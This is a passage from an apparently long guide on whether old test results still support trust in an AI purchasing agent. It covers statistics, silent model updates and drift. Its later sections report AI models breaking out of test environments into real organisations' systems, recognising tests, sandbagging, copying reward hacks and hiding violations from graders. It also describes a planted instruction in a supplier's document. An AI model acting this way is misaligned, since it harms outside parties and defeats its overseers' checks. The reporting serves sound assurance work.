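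*AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of the risks that agents create while they work, applies the same principle to similar cases. Its test cases derive from 76 source tasks. To calculate a margin of error, its developers drew 76 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and included every case from each task drawn. They did this 5,000 times and based the margin on the spread of the results.

This method fails for a clean record. If all 60 cases passed, every redrawn sample will also be clean, and the interval will shrink to a single point at zero failures. The assurer also can't estimate the correlation from 60 identical results, and has to take it from other tests in which some cases failed, or assume the worst and count groups instead of cases. It helps to plan for this when choosing the sample. Sixty different requests, each run once, give more information about the overall failure rate than six requests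 run ten times each, but only repeated runs show whether the agent treats the same request consistently.

### The limits of failure-free testing

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants had to interpret clean test records decades before anyone deployed AI agents. Their systems must fail so rarely that nobody expects to see a failure during testing, so a clean record is often the only evidence they have. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what such a record proves.

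Bayesian statistics starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and revises it in light of evidence. An observer who starts with no knowledge of a program, then sees it run for t₀ hours without failing, should estimate its probability of surviving another t hours as t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, that gives the program a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 hours and a 9% chance of surviving another 10,000.

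A similar formula applies to separate cases. If an assurer starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees n clean cases, the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 60 clean cases, the probability that the next 60 are also clean is 61/121, or about 50%. For a week of 5,000 cases, the probability is about 1.2%.

Few assurers begin in complete ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini accept that people may dispute how they represent such ignorance. But starting from a different belief helps only if there is good reason for it. Suppose a program must have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and its developers can test it for only a thousand hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that the developers would essentially have to believe, before testing began, that the program met this target.

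Such a belief could come from experience with similar products, a proven development process or a mathematical proof. Littlewood and Strigini found that each of these adds some confidence, but not enough to close the gap. Experience with similar products helps only if the new product really is similar, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity between programs. An assurer has even less basis for claiming that a new language model resembles an old one in the ways that matter.

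Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion without using prior beliefs. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours, so the expected wait for a first failure when testing one copy is more than a million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, it would still be 114 years. Their calculation assumes a constant failure rate, and they note that a varying rate would require even more testing.

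Butler and Finelli also identified an exception: if a system receives inputs rarely and a tester can process them quickly, a short test can cover years of use. In their example, a system that receives one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to test would need 16 days of testing. A purchasing agent receives requests far more often, but an assurer could run it on simulated requests much faster than real ones arrive. The test is then limited by the time needed to decide whether each result was correct, as Butler and Finelli also noted. A simulation can produce 30,000 decisions overnight, but a person or another system still has to check them.

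### The case for relying on past operation

The strongest argument for using past operation as evidence begins with a claim about only the near future. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) uses the example of a new type of aircraft. The type may make 100 million to a billion flights over its lifetime, but it might make only 1,000 test flights before certification. Those tests can't justify confidence in the whole lifetime, but together with evidence from design and development, they may justify confidence in the few aircraft that will fly in the first six months. If nothing goes wrong, those flights support confidence in a larger fleet for the next six months, and so on, in a process engineers call bootstrapping.

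The argument depends heavily on the possibility that the software has no relevant fault. Suppose an assurer is initially 90% confident that a control has no faults, and assumes nothing about its failure rate if it does have one. If the control then runs for some period without failing, the probability that it will run for another period of the same length without failing is at least 97%, whatever that failure rate might be. The probability is at least about 93% for a period ten times as long, and at least 90% for a period of any length. An observer with no prior knowledge would give the control a 50% chance of getting through the next period of equal length without failing.

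This calculation is a simple form of conservative Bayesian inference, which gives the least favourable result consistent with the assessor's assumptions. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes how researchers have combined this method with staged deployment of self-driving vehicles. Early stages limit the possible harm, and safe operation gradually strengthens the prediction for the next stage.

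It may be reasonable to be 90% confident that a spending cap in the payment software has no faults, since someone can read the code and test it at the limit. That confidence is much harder to defend for an agent that decides whether to approve an exception. If the agent's output varies by chance, its failure rate is probably above zero, even if tiny. Once a perfect control is ruled out, confidence is no longer guaranteed to be at least 90%, and it again depends mainly on the number of clean cases.

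Bootstrapping also works only if the system and its use stay the same and people notice failures when they happen. A numerical example in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) shows that, after a change of setting, the confidence that old operation can provide eventually levels off. Staged deployment can still make sense for an agent even if the fault-free assumption fails. The company could first let the agent approve small exceptions in one department, with a person checking every decision, and extend its authority as the number of clean cases grows. This limits the damage from early mistakes, but each extension must be justified by the number of cases checked.

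### Rare and severe failures

Rare failures are most troublesome when they are also expensive. Suppose the agent handles 5,000 requests a week and approves a fraudulent supplier once in every 10,000, or once every two weeks on average. A random sample of 60 requests would include no such approval 99.4% of the time. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one in 10,000, an assurer would need about 30,000 clean, independent cases, or six weeks of requests with every decision checked. Showing that it is no higher than one in a million would take about three million cases.

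Testing and repairing a system doesn't solve this problem, because the faults that cause errors most often tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of execution. As the remaining faults cause errors less often, finding the next one takes longer and repairing it improves the system less.

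Averages can also hide the danger. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1% could still have a good average. In their customer-service tests, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violations and severe violations were rare, but each model completed only 130 runs of those tasks. Even if all the runs had been independent and free of severe violations, the upper bound on a model's severe violation rate would have been 2.3%.

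An assurer is more likely to find failures by testing for them deliberately. Suppose one request in 1,000 comes from a fraudulent supplier, and the agent approves a tenth of these. The overall rate is again one in 10,000. But an assurer who submits 60 independent requests from invented fraudulent suppliers has a 99.8% chance of catching at least one wrong approval. If the agent approves none of the 60, the 4.9% bound applies only to the kinds of fraud that the assurer thought to test.

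When nobody can run enough tests for a type of failure, limiting the damage it can do may be more useful than adding tests. If the payment software blocks every order above $10,000, the agent can still approve a fraudulent supplier, but no single order can cost the company more than that. The company would need a separate limit on total spending to stop the agent from placing the same bad order hundreds of times.

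## Finding out what has changed since the test

The assurer can use the purchasing agent's January test result as evidence in June only if they know how the agent has changed since the test. Someone records the agent's configuration at the time of the test. Before relying on the result, the assurer records the configuration again and lists every difference between the two records. Some changes don't appear in the company's own files, so the assurer also has to look for changes in how the agent behaves.

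### The configuration record

A useful record lets someone unfamiliar with the system tell whether two configurations are the same. For example, it includes the full text of the instructions rather than a note that they were "the January version". For long files, the company can also store a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the contents do. A hash shows whether two files differ but not how, so the company has to keep the files as well.

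COSO's bill of materials is a useful starting point. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives a longer list of things that can change, adding persistent memory, learned skills, the routing of requests, and subagents, which are helpers that the main agent directs. The table shows what to record for each source of change and whether the company that deploys the agent can expect to hear about it.

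| What may change | What to record at the baseline | Would anyone tell the company? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, dated version, settings, and any server identifier that the provider returns | Usually for a new dated version or a retirement; often not for an update behind the same name or a fault on the provider's servers |
| Instructions | Full text, including any that a vendor adds | Yes, if its own staff follow change control; perhaps not, if a vendor writes them |
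| Tools and permissions | Versions, descriptions and access rights | Yes for permissions that it grants; not always for an outside tool's code |
| Data sources | A dated copy or hash, and the owner's name | Only if the owner reports changes |
| Memory and learned skills | A dated copy | No, because they change in the course of ordinary work |
| Other connected agents | Their owners, their versions and what they exchange with this agent | Only if their owners have agreed to |
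| Environment | Conditions that the test took for granted, such as prices, suppliers and policies | Usually not; the company has to notice for itself |

For the purchasing agent, a comparison would immediately show the supplier database and the permission to approve small exceptions. It would show the model update only if the provider had changed the version name. If the agent keeps a memory, that memory now reflects more than 100,000 further requests.

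Two matching records don't rule out a change that someone made and reversed in between, so an assurer who must reach a conclusion about the whole period also needs a dated log of changes.

Often nobody recorded the agent's setup at the time of the test. The assurer can try to reconstruct it from change tickets, old invoices, the provider's release notes and the agent's own logs. Some entries will stay blank, which is not evidence that nothing changed.

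### Updates behind an unchanged model name

Providers commonly offer a model under a general name and under dated names. Each dated name refers to one version, but the provider can switch the general name to a newer version at any time. A company that uses the general name then gets the newer version without doing anything.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 the same questions. In the first edition of the paper, accuracy at judging whether each of 500 numbers was prime fell from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of answers that ran as written fell from 52% to 10%.

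*Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argues that the model's default answer had changed, while its ability to recognise primes had been poor all along. Many readers had concluded that GPT-4 had become much less capable, but all 500 numbers in the test were prime. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried composite numbers, the March version tended to call nearly everything prime and the June version nearly everything composite. Chen and colleagues later added composite numbers and still found a fall in accuracy, so the two teams didn't fully agree. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, which is about what a model would score by giving the same answer every time.

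The programming result had a simpler explanation. The June version wrapped its code in formatting marks, which stopped the code from running. Once Chen and colleagues removed the marks, about 70% of its answers passed, more than in March.

Narayanan and Kapoor were right that the tests confused behaviour with capability. But a change in behaviour alone is enough to cause trouble for an assurer. A company whose software ran GPT-4's code directly would have found that most of it suddenly failed, however good the code was. A purchasing agent that starts to treat doubtful requests as routine has changed in a way that affects the control, even if it could still classify them correctly when asked carefully.

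These results are now mainly of historical interest, but providers have since reported changes to their models. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more likely to flatter and agree with users, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The model's name did not change. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), this was one of several major updates to GPT-4o since its launch a year earlier.

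Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations of the update looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update. Similarly, if a purchasing company tested only whether its agent read prices and policies correctly, it might not discover that the agent had become easier to persuade with a weak excuse.

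### Faults on the provider's servers

A model can also give different answers although the model itself has not changed. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic described three overlapping faults that degraded its Claude models in August and early September of that year:

- *Routing.* From 5 August, Anthropic's system sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a version that handles longer texts. This affected about 0.8% of requests at first. A change in how the system spread its load on 29 August made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.
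- *Corrupted output.* A faulty setting, introduced on 25 August, occasionally made words very likely that should hardly ever appear. Some users who wrote in English got stray Thai or Chinese characters in reply.
- *Word selection.* A change to the code that chooses the next word exposed a hidden bug in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The bug sometimes caused the software to overlook the most probable word.

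The routing fault affected users unevenly, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later requests from the same user were likely to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in this period had at least one message misrouted. A company could therefore have had many bad answers, or none, in a week when the overall rate was low.

Anthropic took weeks to understand the problem. Its evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The faults also produced different symptoms on different hardware. Customers' records would not have shown any of this, because the model name stayed the same and Anthropic could not announce a change it didn't yet know about.

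### Instructions, tools and data

Companies should know about changes to their own instructions, but change control only works if people follow it. In May 2025, the Grok chatbot began bringing up claims about violence against white South Africans in reply to unrelated questions. Its developer, xAI, said someone had changed the bot's instructions without authorisation and bypassed the usual review. Comparing the instructions in use with the approved text would have revealed the change at once. An assurer should therefore copy the text from the running system, not from the document that describes it.

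Changes to outside tools are harder to track. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported on postmark-mcp, a small program that lets AI agents send email. It had worked normally through 15 versions, but the next version secretly copied every message to an outside address. After that update, an agent using the tool would still have had the same model, instructions and tool name. A company that recorded the version number and didn't let the tool update itself would have noticed the difference.

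New permissions are usually easy to find, since somebody has to grant them, but staff may not think of them as changes to the agent. For example, if an administrator gives a group of accounts access to the payment system, and the agent uses one of those accounts, the agent can do more than before even though nobody has modified the agent itself.

It is useful to record the features of a data source that affect decisions, such as which suppliers the database lists, what each field means and who may edit it. Recording every new price would be pointless, because prices change all the time. For example, the label "approved" might originally mean that somebody has checked a supplier. If the database's owner starts to apply it to suppliers as soon as they register, the agent will treat unchecked suppliers as routine. The owner may think the change is a minor administrative matter and tell nobody.

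### Memory and learned skills

Some agents store lessons from earlier tasks and consult them later. This can improve their work, but it can also undo behaviour that testers had confirmed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) calls this misevolution.

In one experiment, a programming agent built on the model Qwen3-Coder-480B refused 99.4% of 160 requests for malicious code. After it had accumulated experience from its own past work, it refused 54.4% of them, and the share of requests for which it produced working malicious code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Nobody had retrained the model or asked the agent to be less careful.

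Shao and colleagues also describe a customer-service agent that remembers which of its actions earned high ratings. Since customers like refunds, the agent may learn to offer refunds to people who never asked for them. A purchasing agent could go wrong in the same way if its memory recorded that approvals brought thanks and referrals brought complaints.

The programming experiment used one agent and a single set of malicious requests, so it is weak evidence of how often memory weakens an ordinary business agent, but it does show that the effect can be large. A company that recorded only the model version and the instructions would have seen no change.

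Some experimental systems go further than storing lessons. Shajari cites one called Continual Harness, in which an agent rewrites its own instructions, skills and memory as it works. In another, Harness-Zero, developers train an agent inside software designed to surround it, build the resulting behaviour into the model, and then remove the software. Comparing the surrounding software before and after would show that it had been removed, but not that the model had kept the behaviour it produced.

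An assurer who has a copy of the agent's memory from January can check whether memory caused a change. The assurer runs the same requests twice on today's agent, once with its present memory and once with the January memory. If only the results with the present memory differ from the baseline, memory is the likely cause. Both runs should use copies of the memory, because otherwise the agent may remember the test requests.

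### Connected agents and the environment

Suppose that staff start using another agent to write their purchasing requests. The requests become longer and more fluent, and each comes with a plausible justification. The purchasing agent has not changed, but it may approve more of them. If another department runs the writing agent, the purchasing team might not know that it exists.

Little established practice exists here. The *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) drew on contributions from leading developers to propose ten principles for managing the risks of agents, but found that practices for systems of several agents and for the supply chains behind agents were still being researched. For now, the company can ask the owners of connected agents to report changes, and keep samples of what those agents send.

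A change in the environment may matter even when every technical component stays the same. Shajari gives the example of a trading agent that testers approved on assumptions about how much prices move and how easily it can buy and sell. A severe market disruption can suddenly make those assumptions false. The test was sound but no longer applies, and Shajari argues that the agent's authority should shrink until there is suitable evidence again.

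To use this idea, the assurer has to write down the assumptions at the time of the test. For the purchasing agent, they might include stable prices, a list of about 300 suppliers and a policy that treats every unlisted supplier as an exception. In June, someone can check whether each assumption still holds. An assumption that nobody thought of in January won't have been written down, which is one reason to test behaviour directly.

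### Detecting an unannounced change of model

Researchers have developed tests for whether a hosted model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (2025), by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, compares answers from commercial services with answers from a trusted copy of the same model. Because a model can answer one question in many ways, the method collects several answers to each question from both sources, then checks whether answers from different sources resemble each other as much as answers from the same source do. Of the 31 services tested that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the versions released by Meta, Llama's developer.

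About a third of the services were offering something other than the name suggested, possibly for harmless reasons such as compressing the model to save money. The method requires a trusted copy of the model, which customers don't have when a provider keeps the model private. They can instead collect answers at the baseline and compare later answers with them.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examined how well such tests detect a substitution that the provider is trying to hide. Methods that use only the text of the answers often missed small changes, such as light compression, and cases where the provider replaced the model for only some requests. Log probabilities, which show the probability the model assigned to each possible next word, gave much better evidence, but many providers don't disclose them.

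When an API provides log probabilities, they can be used to check cheaply whether the model has changed. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked models for a single token, a word or part of a word, and tracked the average log probabilities. This could detect a change as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin and colleagues instead looked for inputs for which a model is almost equally likely to choose either of two next tokens, so that even a slight change to the model alters how often it picks each one. This method doesn't need log probabilities. Such inputs were easy to find for models that answer directly, but may not be for models that reason at length before they answer, which many agents use.

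These methods are so sensitive that they will detect changes of no practical importance, such as one step of further training, which may not affect any purchasing decisions. They also test only the model, so they would miss a new tool or a loosened permission. Because they cost little to run, the assurer can best use them to decide when to run a more expensive test of the agent's work.

### Reference task sets

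A reference task set is a fixed set of tasks that someone reruns at intervals to detect a change in behaviour. For the purchasing agent, it might consist of 200 past requests for which experienced buyers have agreed on the right decision. The agent decides each request without placing any orders. Unlike comparing records, rerunning the tasks can reveal a change whose cause nobody knows.

Suppose the agent got 98% of the 200 tasks right in January and 94% in June. The difference might be due to chance, since the agent's output varies. A standard way to judge this is to divide the difference by its standard error, the typical size of the differences that chance alone produces:

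z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, p is their average and n is the number of tasks in each run. If nothing has changed and the tasks are independent, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5% of the time. For the fall from 98% to 94%, the average is 96%, the standard error is 0.0196, and z is 0.04/0.0196, or about 2.0, which is just large enough for the fall to count as detected.

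With 200 tasks, a fall from 98% to 96% gives a z of only about 1.2, which is too low to distinguish the fall from chance. Yet on 5,000 requests a week, it would mean about 100 more wrong decisions. With 1,000 tasks, the same fall gives a z of about 2.6.

| Tasks in each run | Observed fall | z | Chance of detecting a true fall of this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 98% to 94% | 2.0 | About one half |
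| 200 | 98% to 96% | 1.2 | About one fifth |
| 1,000 | 98% to 96% | 2.6 | About three quarters |

The last column allows for chance variation in the results. If the agent's true success rate has fallen to 94%, the June run will sometimes come out at 95% or 96%, and the assurer will see nothing unusual. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall, the company would need about 380 tasks if the true rate has fallen to 94%, and about 1,140 if it has fallen to 96%. A rerun of 200 tasks that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the agent is unchanged.

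The calculation treats the two runs as separate samples, although they use the same tasks. Comparing the results task by task, using McNemar's test, can give a clearer answer. The agent passed 196 tasks in January and 188 in June. If it failed eight tasks in June that it had passed in January, and no tasks changed the other way, a split that one-sided would occur by chance only once in 128 tries. If it failed 12 tasks that it had passed in January, and passed all four that it had failed, the net fall would be the same, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 13 tries.

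As with the 60 January cases, similar tasks provide less evidence than independent ones. If the 200 tasks came in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.5, they would provide only about as much information as 36 independent tasks, and even the fall to 94% could easily be due to chance. Frequent reruns, by contrast, cause false alarms. An assurer who runs the set every week with the same threshold can expect two or three a year, about half of them apparent improvements.

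The choice of tasks matters as much as their number. Chen and colleagues' first test contained only prime numbers, so a change in the model's default answer looked like a collapse in ability. A reference set containing only requests that the agent should refer to a person would have the same flaw, because an agent that referred everything would get full marks. The set also needs requests that the agent should handle itself, and the assurer should look at the success rate for each kind separately. It also helps to store the agent's full trajectories, not only its decisions.

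A fixed set of tasks resembles live work less and less over time. It can still detect change, because the tasks stay constant, but a steady score doesn't measure how the agent handles kinds of request that have appeared since January. If staff adjust the instructions until the agent passes these particular tasks, the score will rise without the agent's other work improving.

### Fixing the model version

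Many providers let customers choose a dated version and stay on it. Staying on a dated version is the most useful precaution a company can take against silent updates. It would protect the company from a change like the one between the March and June versions of GPT-4, and it lets the company test a new version before adopting it.

Fixing the version keeps only the model the same. Anthropic's faults affected requests for models whose versions had not changed, because the faults were in the software and servers that ran them. Instructions, tools, data, memory, connected agents and the environment can also change. In September 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, published observations from firms on AI and cyber resilience (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). In them, "harness engineering" means the work on the environment, controls and processes around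 a model that make its outputs useful, safe and reliable. If reliability depends on these as well as the model, fixing the version preserves only part of what the January test examined.

A company that stays on an old version misses improvements, including better resistance to people who try to manipulate the agent. Weaknesses in the old version may also become widely known over time.

Eventually, the provider retires the version, and the company using it has to move to another model by a date it didn't choose. Anthropic's published policy has promised customers at least 60 days' notice. OpenAI announced in April 2025 that it would remove a preview of GPT-4.5 from its service for developers, and did so three months later. Once a version is retired, nobody outside the provider can run it, so the company can no longer test how it would have handled a new kind of request.

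Both versions are available during the notice period, so the company can run its reference tasks on each in the same week, hold everything else constant, and attribute any difference to the model. It should run this comparison and save the old version's outputs before the last day of the period.

A firm may have to replace more than the model. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice. According to a law firm's account, National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, one firm had to redesign its product when the underlying model was retired, while another had designed its service so that it didn't depend on a single provider. The second approach makes it easier to keep a service running, but not to keep relying on an old test. If the purchasing agent can switch to a second provider's model during an outage, it needs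 a baseline for each model and a log of which model handled each request.

Contracts can reduce the number of unannounced changes. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that the FCA suggests firms consider stronger rights to be notified of model updates that might affect them. The FCA also found that some firms had accepted vendors' assurances without testing them. Even where a contract requires notice, an assurer shouldn't treat a vendor's silence as proof that nothing has changed, because the vendor will report a change only if it knows about it and considers it important.

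A company can avoid model retirement by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own servers. It then controls when the model changes and can bring back the January version years later. But it also becomes responsible for running the model correctly, and its engineers can make mistakes like Anthropic's.

### Agent inventories

A company can compare configurations only for agents that it knows about. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) notes that the FCA encourages firms to keep inventories of their AI agents so that they can monitor and manage them. The FCA's examples apply to AI that a firm builds or buys and, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) explains, to AI embedded in another system. Embedded AI is easy to overlook because a company may have bought its purchasing software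 years ago and received an agent in a routine upgrade. The examples create no new requirements, and firms can decide what is proportionate.

A Bank of England and FCA survey published on 26 October 2026 found that 80% of the 105 financial firms that completed the full questionnaire had deployed agents, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The results describe only the firms that took part, and firms that use AI may have been more willing to complete the questionnaire.

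Inventories seem to be less common, though the evidence is weak. The Gulf News article reports that only 34% of more than 800 leaders in governance, risk, compliance and IT said their organisations kept a formal inventory of AI models. The author's firm commissioned that research, and the question was about models, not agents. A company could list every model it uses and still not know that three departments have built agents on one of them, each with different permissions.

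For an assurer, the most useful inventory has one entry per agent, with its owner, purpose, model version, tools, permissions and connected agents. Each entry also lists the controls that apply to the agent, the date of each control's baseline and the location of the configuration record. When a provider announces a model update, the company can then find every agent that uses the model and every old test result the update might affect. Gulf News points out that an inventory without those links shows what exists but not whether a change matters to a control.

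An inventory also goes out of date. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that some firms had not adapted their monitoring as their systems changed. An assurer can check an inventory by looking for agents in the company's other records. Payment records show which providers the company pays, network logs show which models its computers contact, and the access system shows which accounts belong to software rather than people. Any agent that appears in these records but not in the inventory has probably never had a baseline.

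## Checking whether the test resembled live use

A test result can mislead even if nobody has changed the agent since the test. Suppose the purchasing agent's configuration in June matched the January record. The January result would still be weak evidence about June if the assurer had tested short, routine requests and staff now send long, unusual ones. Mirto and colleagues call this an environment mismatch. Conventional testing assumes that a tester can reproduce operating conditions with stable stand-ins for other systems, but an agent's behaviour depends on live services, changing data and how people respond.

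### The operational profile

A system's operational profile is the mix of tasks, inputs and conditions it meets in live use. Its failure rate depends on this profile as well as on the system itself. Suppose the purchasing agent mishandles 1% of routine requests and 20% of exceptions. If five requests in every 60 are exceptions, it gets 2.6% of all requests wrong. If a reorganisation raises the share of exceptions to 30%, it gets 6.7% wrong, although the agent hasn't changed.

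In January, the assurer sampled only exceptions. Suppose it had instead drawn 60 cases from all the agent's requests, 55 routine and five exceptions, and the agent had handled all 60 correctly. The upper bound on the overall failure rate would still be 4.9%. But the bound for exceptions would rest on only five passes, making it 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. If the company gets 500 exceptions a week, this result is consistent with the agent mishandling up to about 225 of them. The agent that gets a fifth of its exceptions wrong would pass such a test about 19% of the time.

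Testers can fix this by sampling each kind of request separately, then weighting the results by each kind's share of live work. Testing sixty exceptions without a failure would lower the upper bound on the failure rate for exceptions to 4.9%. The failure rate for any kind of request the test left out could be as high as 100%. If such requests make up a tenth of live work, the bound on the overall failure rate rises from 4.9% to about 14%.

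To estimate how common each type of request is in live use, the assurer can have someone sort a sample of several weeks' requests by hand. The agent's own labels are unreliable for this, because an agent that mistakes exceptions for routine requests will undercount exceptions.

### Comparing test and live conditions

Test and live conditions can differ in more than task mix. The table uses invented details to compare the purchasing agent's 200 reference tasks with its live work in June.

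| Condition | Reference tasks | Live use in June |
|---|---|---|
| Task mix | Requests from last year | Also includes requests from a new subsidiary |
| Task length | About five steps | Up to 20 steps |
| Available tools | A copy of the supplier database that always responds | A live database that is sometimes slow or out of date |
| Hostile inputs | None | Suppliers' documents, some of which may try to manipulate the agent |
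| Other agents | None | Another agent writes many of the requests |
| Stakes | No money moves | Orders are binding |

Task length matters because each extra step is another chance for error. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, it completes five steps without error 95% of the time and 20 steps only 82% of the time. The real difference may be smaller because some agents notice and repair their mistakes, but a test of short tasks can't show whether a particular agent does.

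Stand-in tools usually fail less often than the live tools they replace. The agent addendum to the Australian Government's AI technical standard requires government agencies to evaluate how agents interact with their tools, including whether the tools respond consistently and recover from faults. Agencies must also test how agents cope with unexpected inputs. For the purchasing agent, an assurer could make the copied database time out or return an old price, and see whether the agent asks a person or guesses.

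Hostile inputs are rare in ordinary samples because most suppliers are honest. But a dishonest supplier might add a sentence to a quotation instructing any AI agent that reads it to treat the supplier as approved. An agent that was never tested on such a sentence has no record of resisting it, however many ordinary requests it has handled.

What other agents leave in shared records can change how an agent behaves. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments in which agents saw a record of how another agent had cheated on a task. The agents were far more likely to copy the cheat if the record marked it as accepted than if the record marked it as rejected or gave no verdict. In one experiment, copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included one added line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. A test in which the agent starts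 with an empty shared record would miss this influence.

### Anthropic's unsealed test environment

Testers can also be wrong about the conditions of their own test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes tests in which Claude models had to find a piece of information hidden on a simulated network. A misconfiguration had left the test environment, which an outside partner called Irregular provided, connected to the internet. Anthropic had assumed there was no connection, and the models' instructions included the same claim. In six runs, the models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

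The earliest incidents happened in April, but Anthropic discovered them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. The two organisations it had managed to contact hadn't noticed anything either. The incidents occurred in six runs, or about one in 23,500, so a random sample of 60 transcripts would have missed all of them more than 99% of the time.

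Anthropic acknowledged in a later post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. It said it also needed explicit limits in the instructions, monitoring that can intervene in real time, and a procedure for verifying that an environment is sealed. An assurer who runs the purchasing agent on simulated requests needs similar checks. Before the test, someone can confirm from inside the test environment that the live ordering system is out of reach. Afterwards, the ordering system's log will show whether any orders came through.

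Another difference from live use was deliberate. Anthropic ran the models without the misuse filters and monitoring it adds to generally available models, because it wanted to measure what the models could do. It says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour. The six runs are therefore evidence of how the models behave without those safeguards, but they give little indication of how often customers would see such behaviour.

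### Evaluation awareness

An assurer who draws a conclusion about 5,000 requests from a test of 60 assumes that the agent treats the 60 like the rest. That assumption fails if the agent can tell which requests are tests and handles them more carefully. Even 10,000 recognisable test cases would show only how the agent behaves when it can tell it is being tested.

Suppose the agent recognises a share t of its tests and never fails those, while its failure rate on everything else is p. Its failure rate in testing is then (1 − t)p. If 60 cases without a failure show that this rate is at most 4.9%, the upper bound on p is higher, at 4.9%/(1 − t).

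| Share of tests recognised | Bound on the failure rate in live use |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 6.1% |
| 50% | 9.7% |
| 90% | 49% |

This is a worst case, because a model that recognises a test may still behave as it otherwise would. Evidence that models recognise tests is therefore separate from evidence that they change their behaviour as a result.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that the share of tests in which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by a large group of independent experts, found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Counts based on written reasoning are hard to interpret because a model may recognise a test without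 writing that it has, or may mention the possibility without taking it into account.

There is less evidence on behaviour, but it includes experiments. Apollo and OpenAI also altered the models' reasoning to add or remove the idea that they were being evaluated. Adding it reduced covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and removing it increased them. Anthropic ran a similar experiment for the system card of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the report it published with that model in September 2025. When its researchers suppressed internal activity associated with recognising a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more frequent. Both experiments used scenarios designed to provoke misconduct, so they don't show how much recognising a test changes the behaviour of an agent doing routine work, such as buying office chairs.

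In the July incidents, recognising that a target was real did not always stop a model. Claude Opus 4.7 eventually recognised this in all four of its runs but carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. An internal research model concluded that its target was real and stopped. Anthropic cautions that this was not a controlled comparison of the three models. The models also took live systems for a test, which is the opposite of the mistake that usually worries testers. A purchasing agent that has been through many simulations might likewise treat a strange but genuine request as an exercise.

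A model that deliberately does worse in tests is difficult to detect, even for people looking for one. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably identify the underperformers, even though it had access to the models' internal workings and could retrain them. Because the first team built in the underperformance, the experiment doesn't show how often it arises by itself.

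### Gans and Holden's model of concealment

An agent that expects an audit might also hide its violations. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their restrictions and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, point out that many of these agents had already obtained the answers they needed by unauthorised means. OpenAI's grader did not check how answers were obtained, but these agents expected such a check and kept going in order to defeat it.

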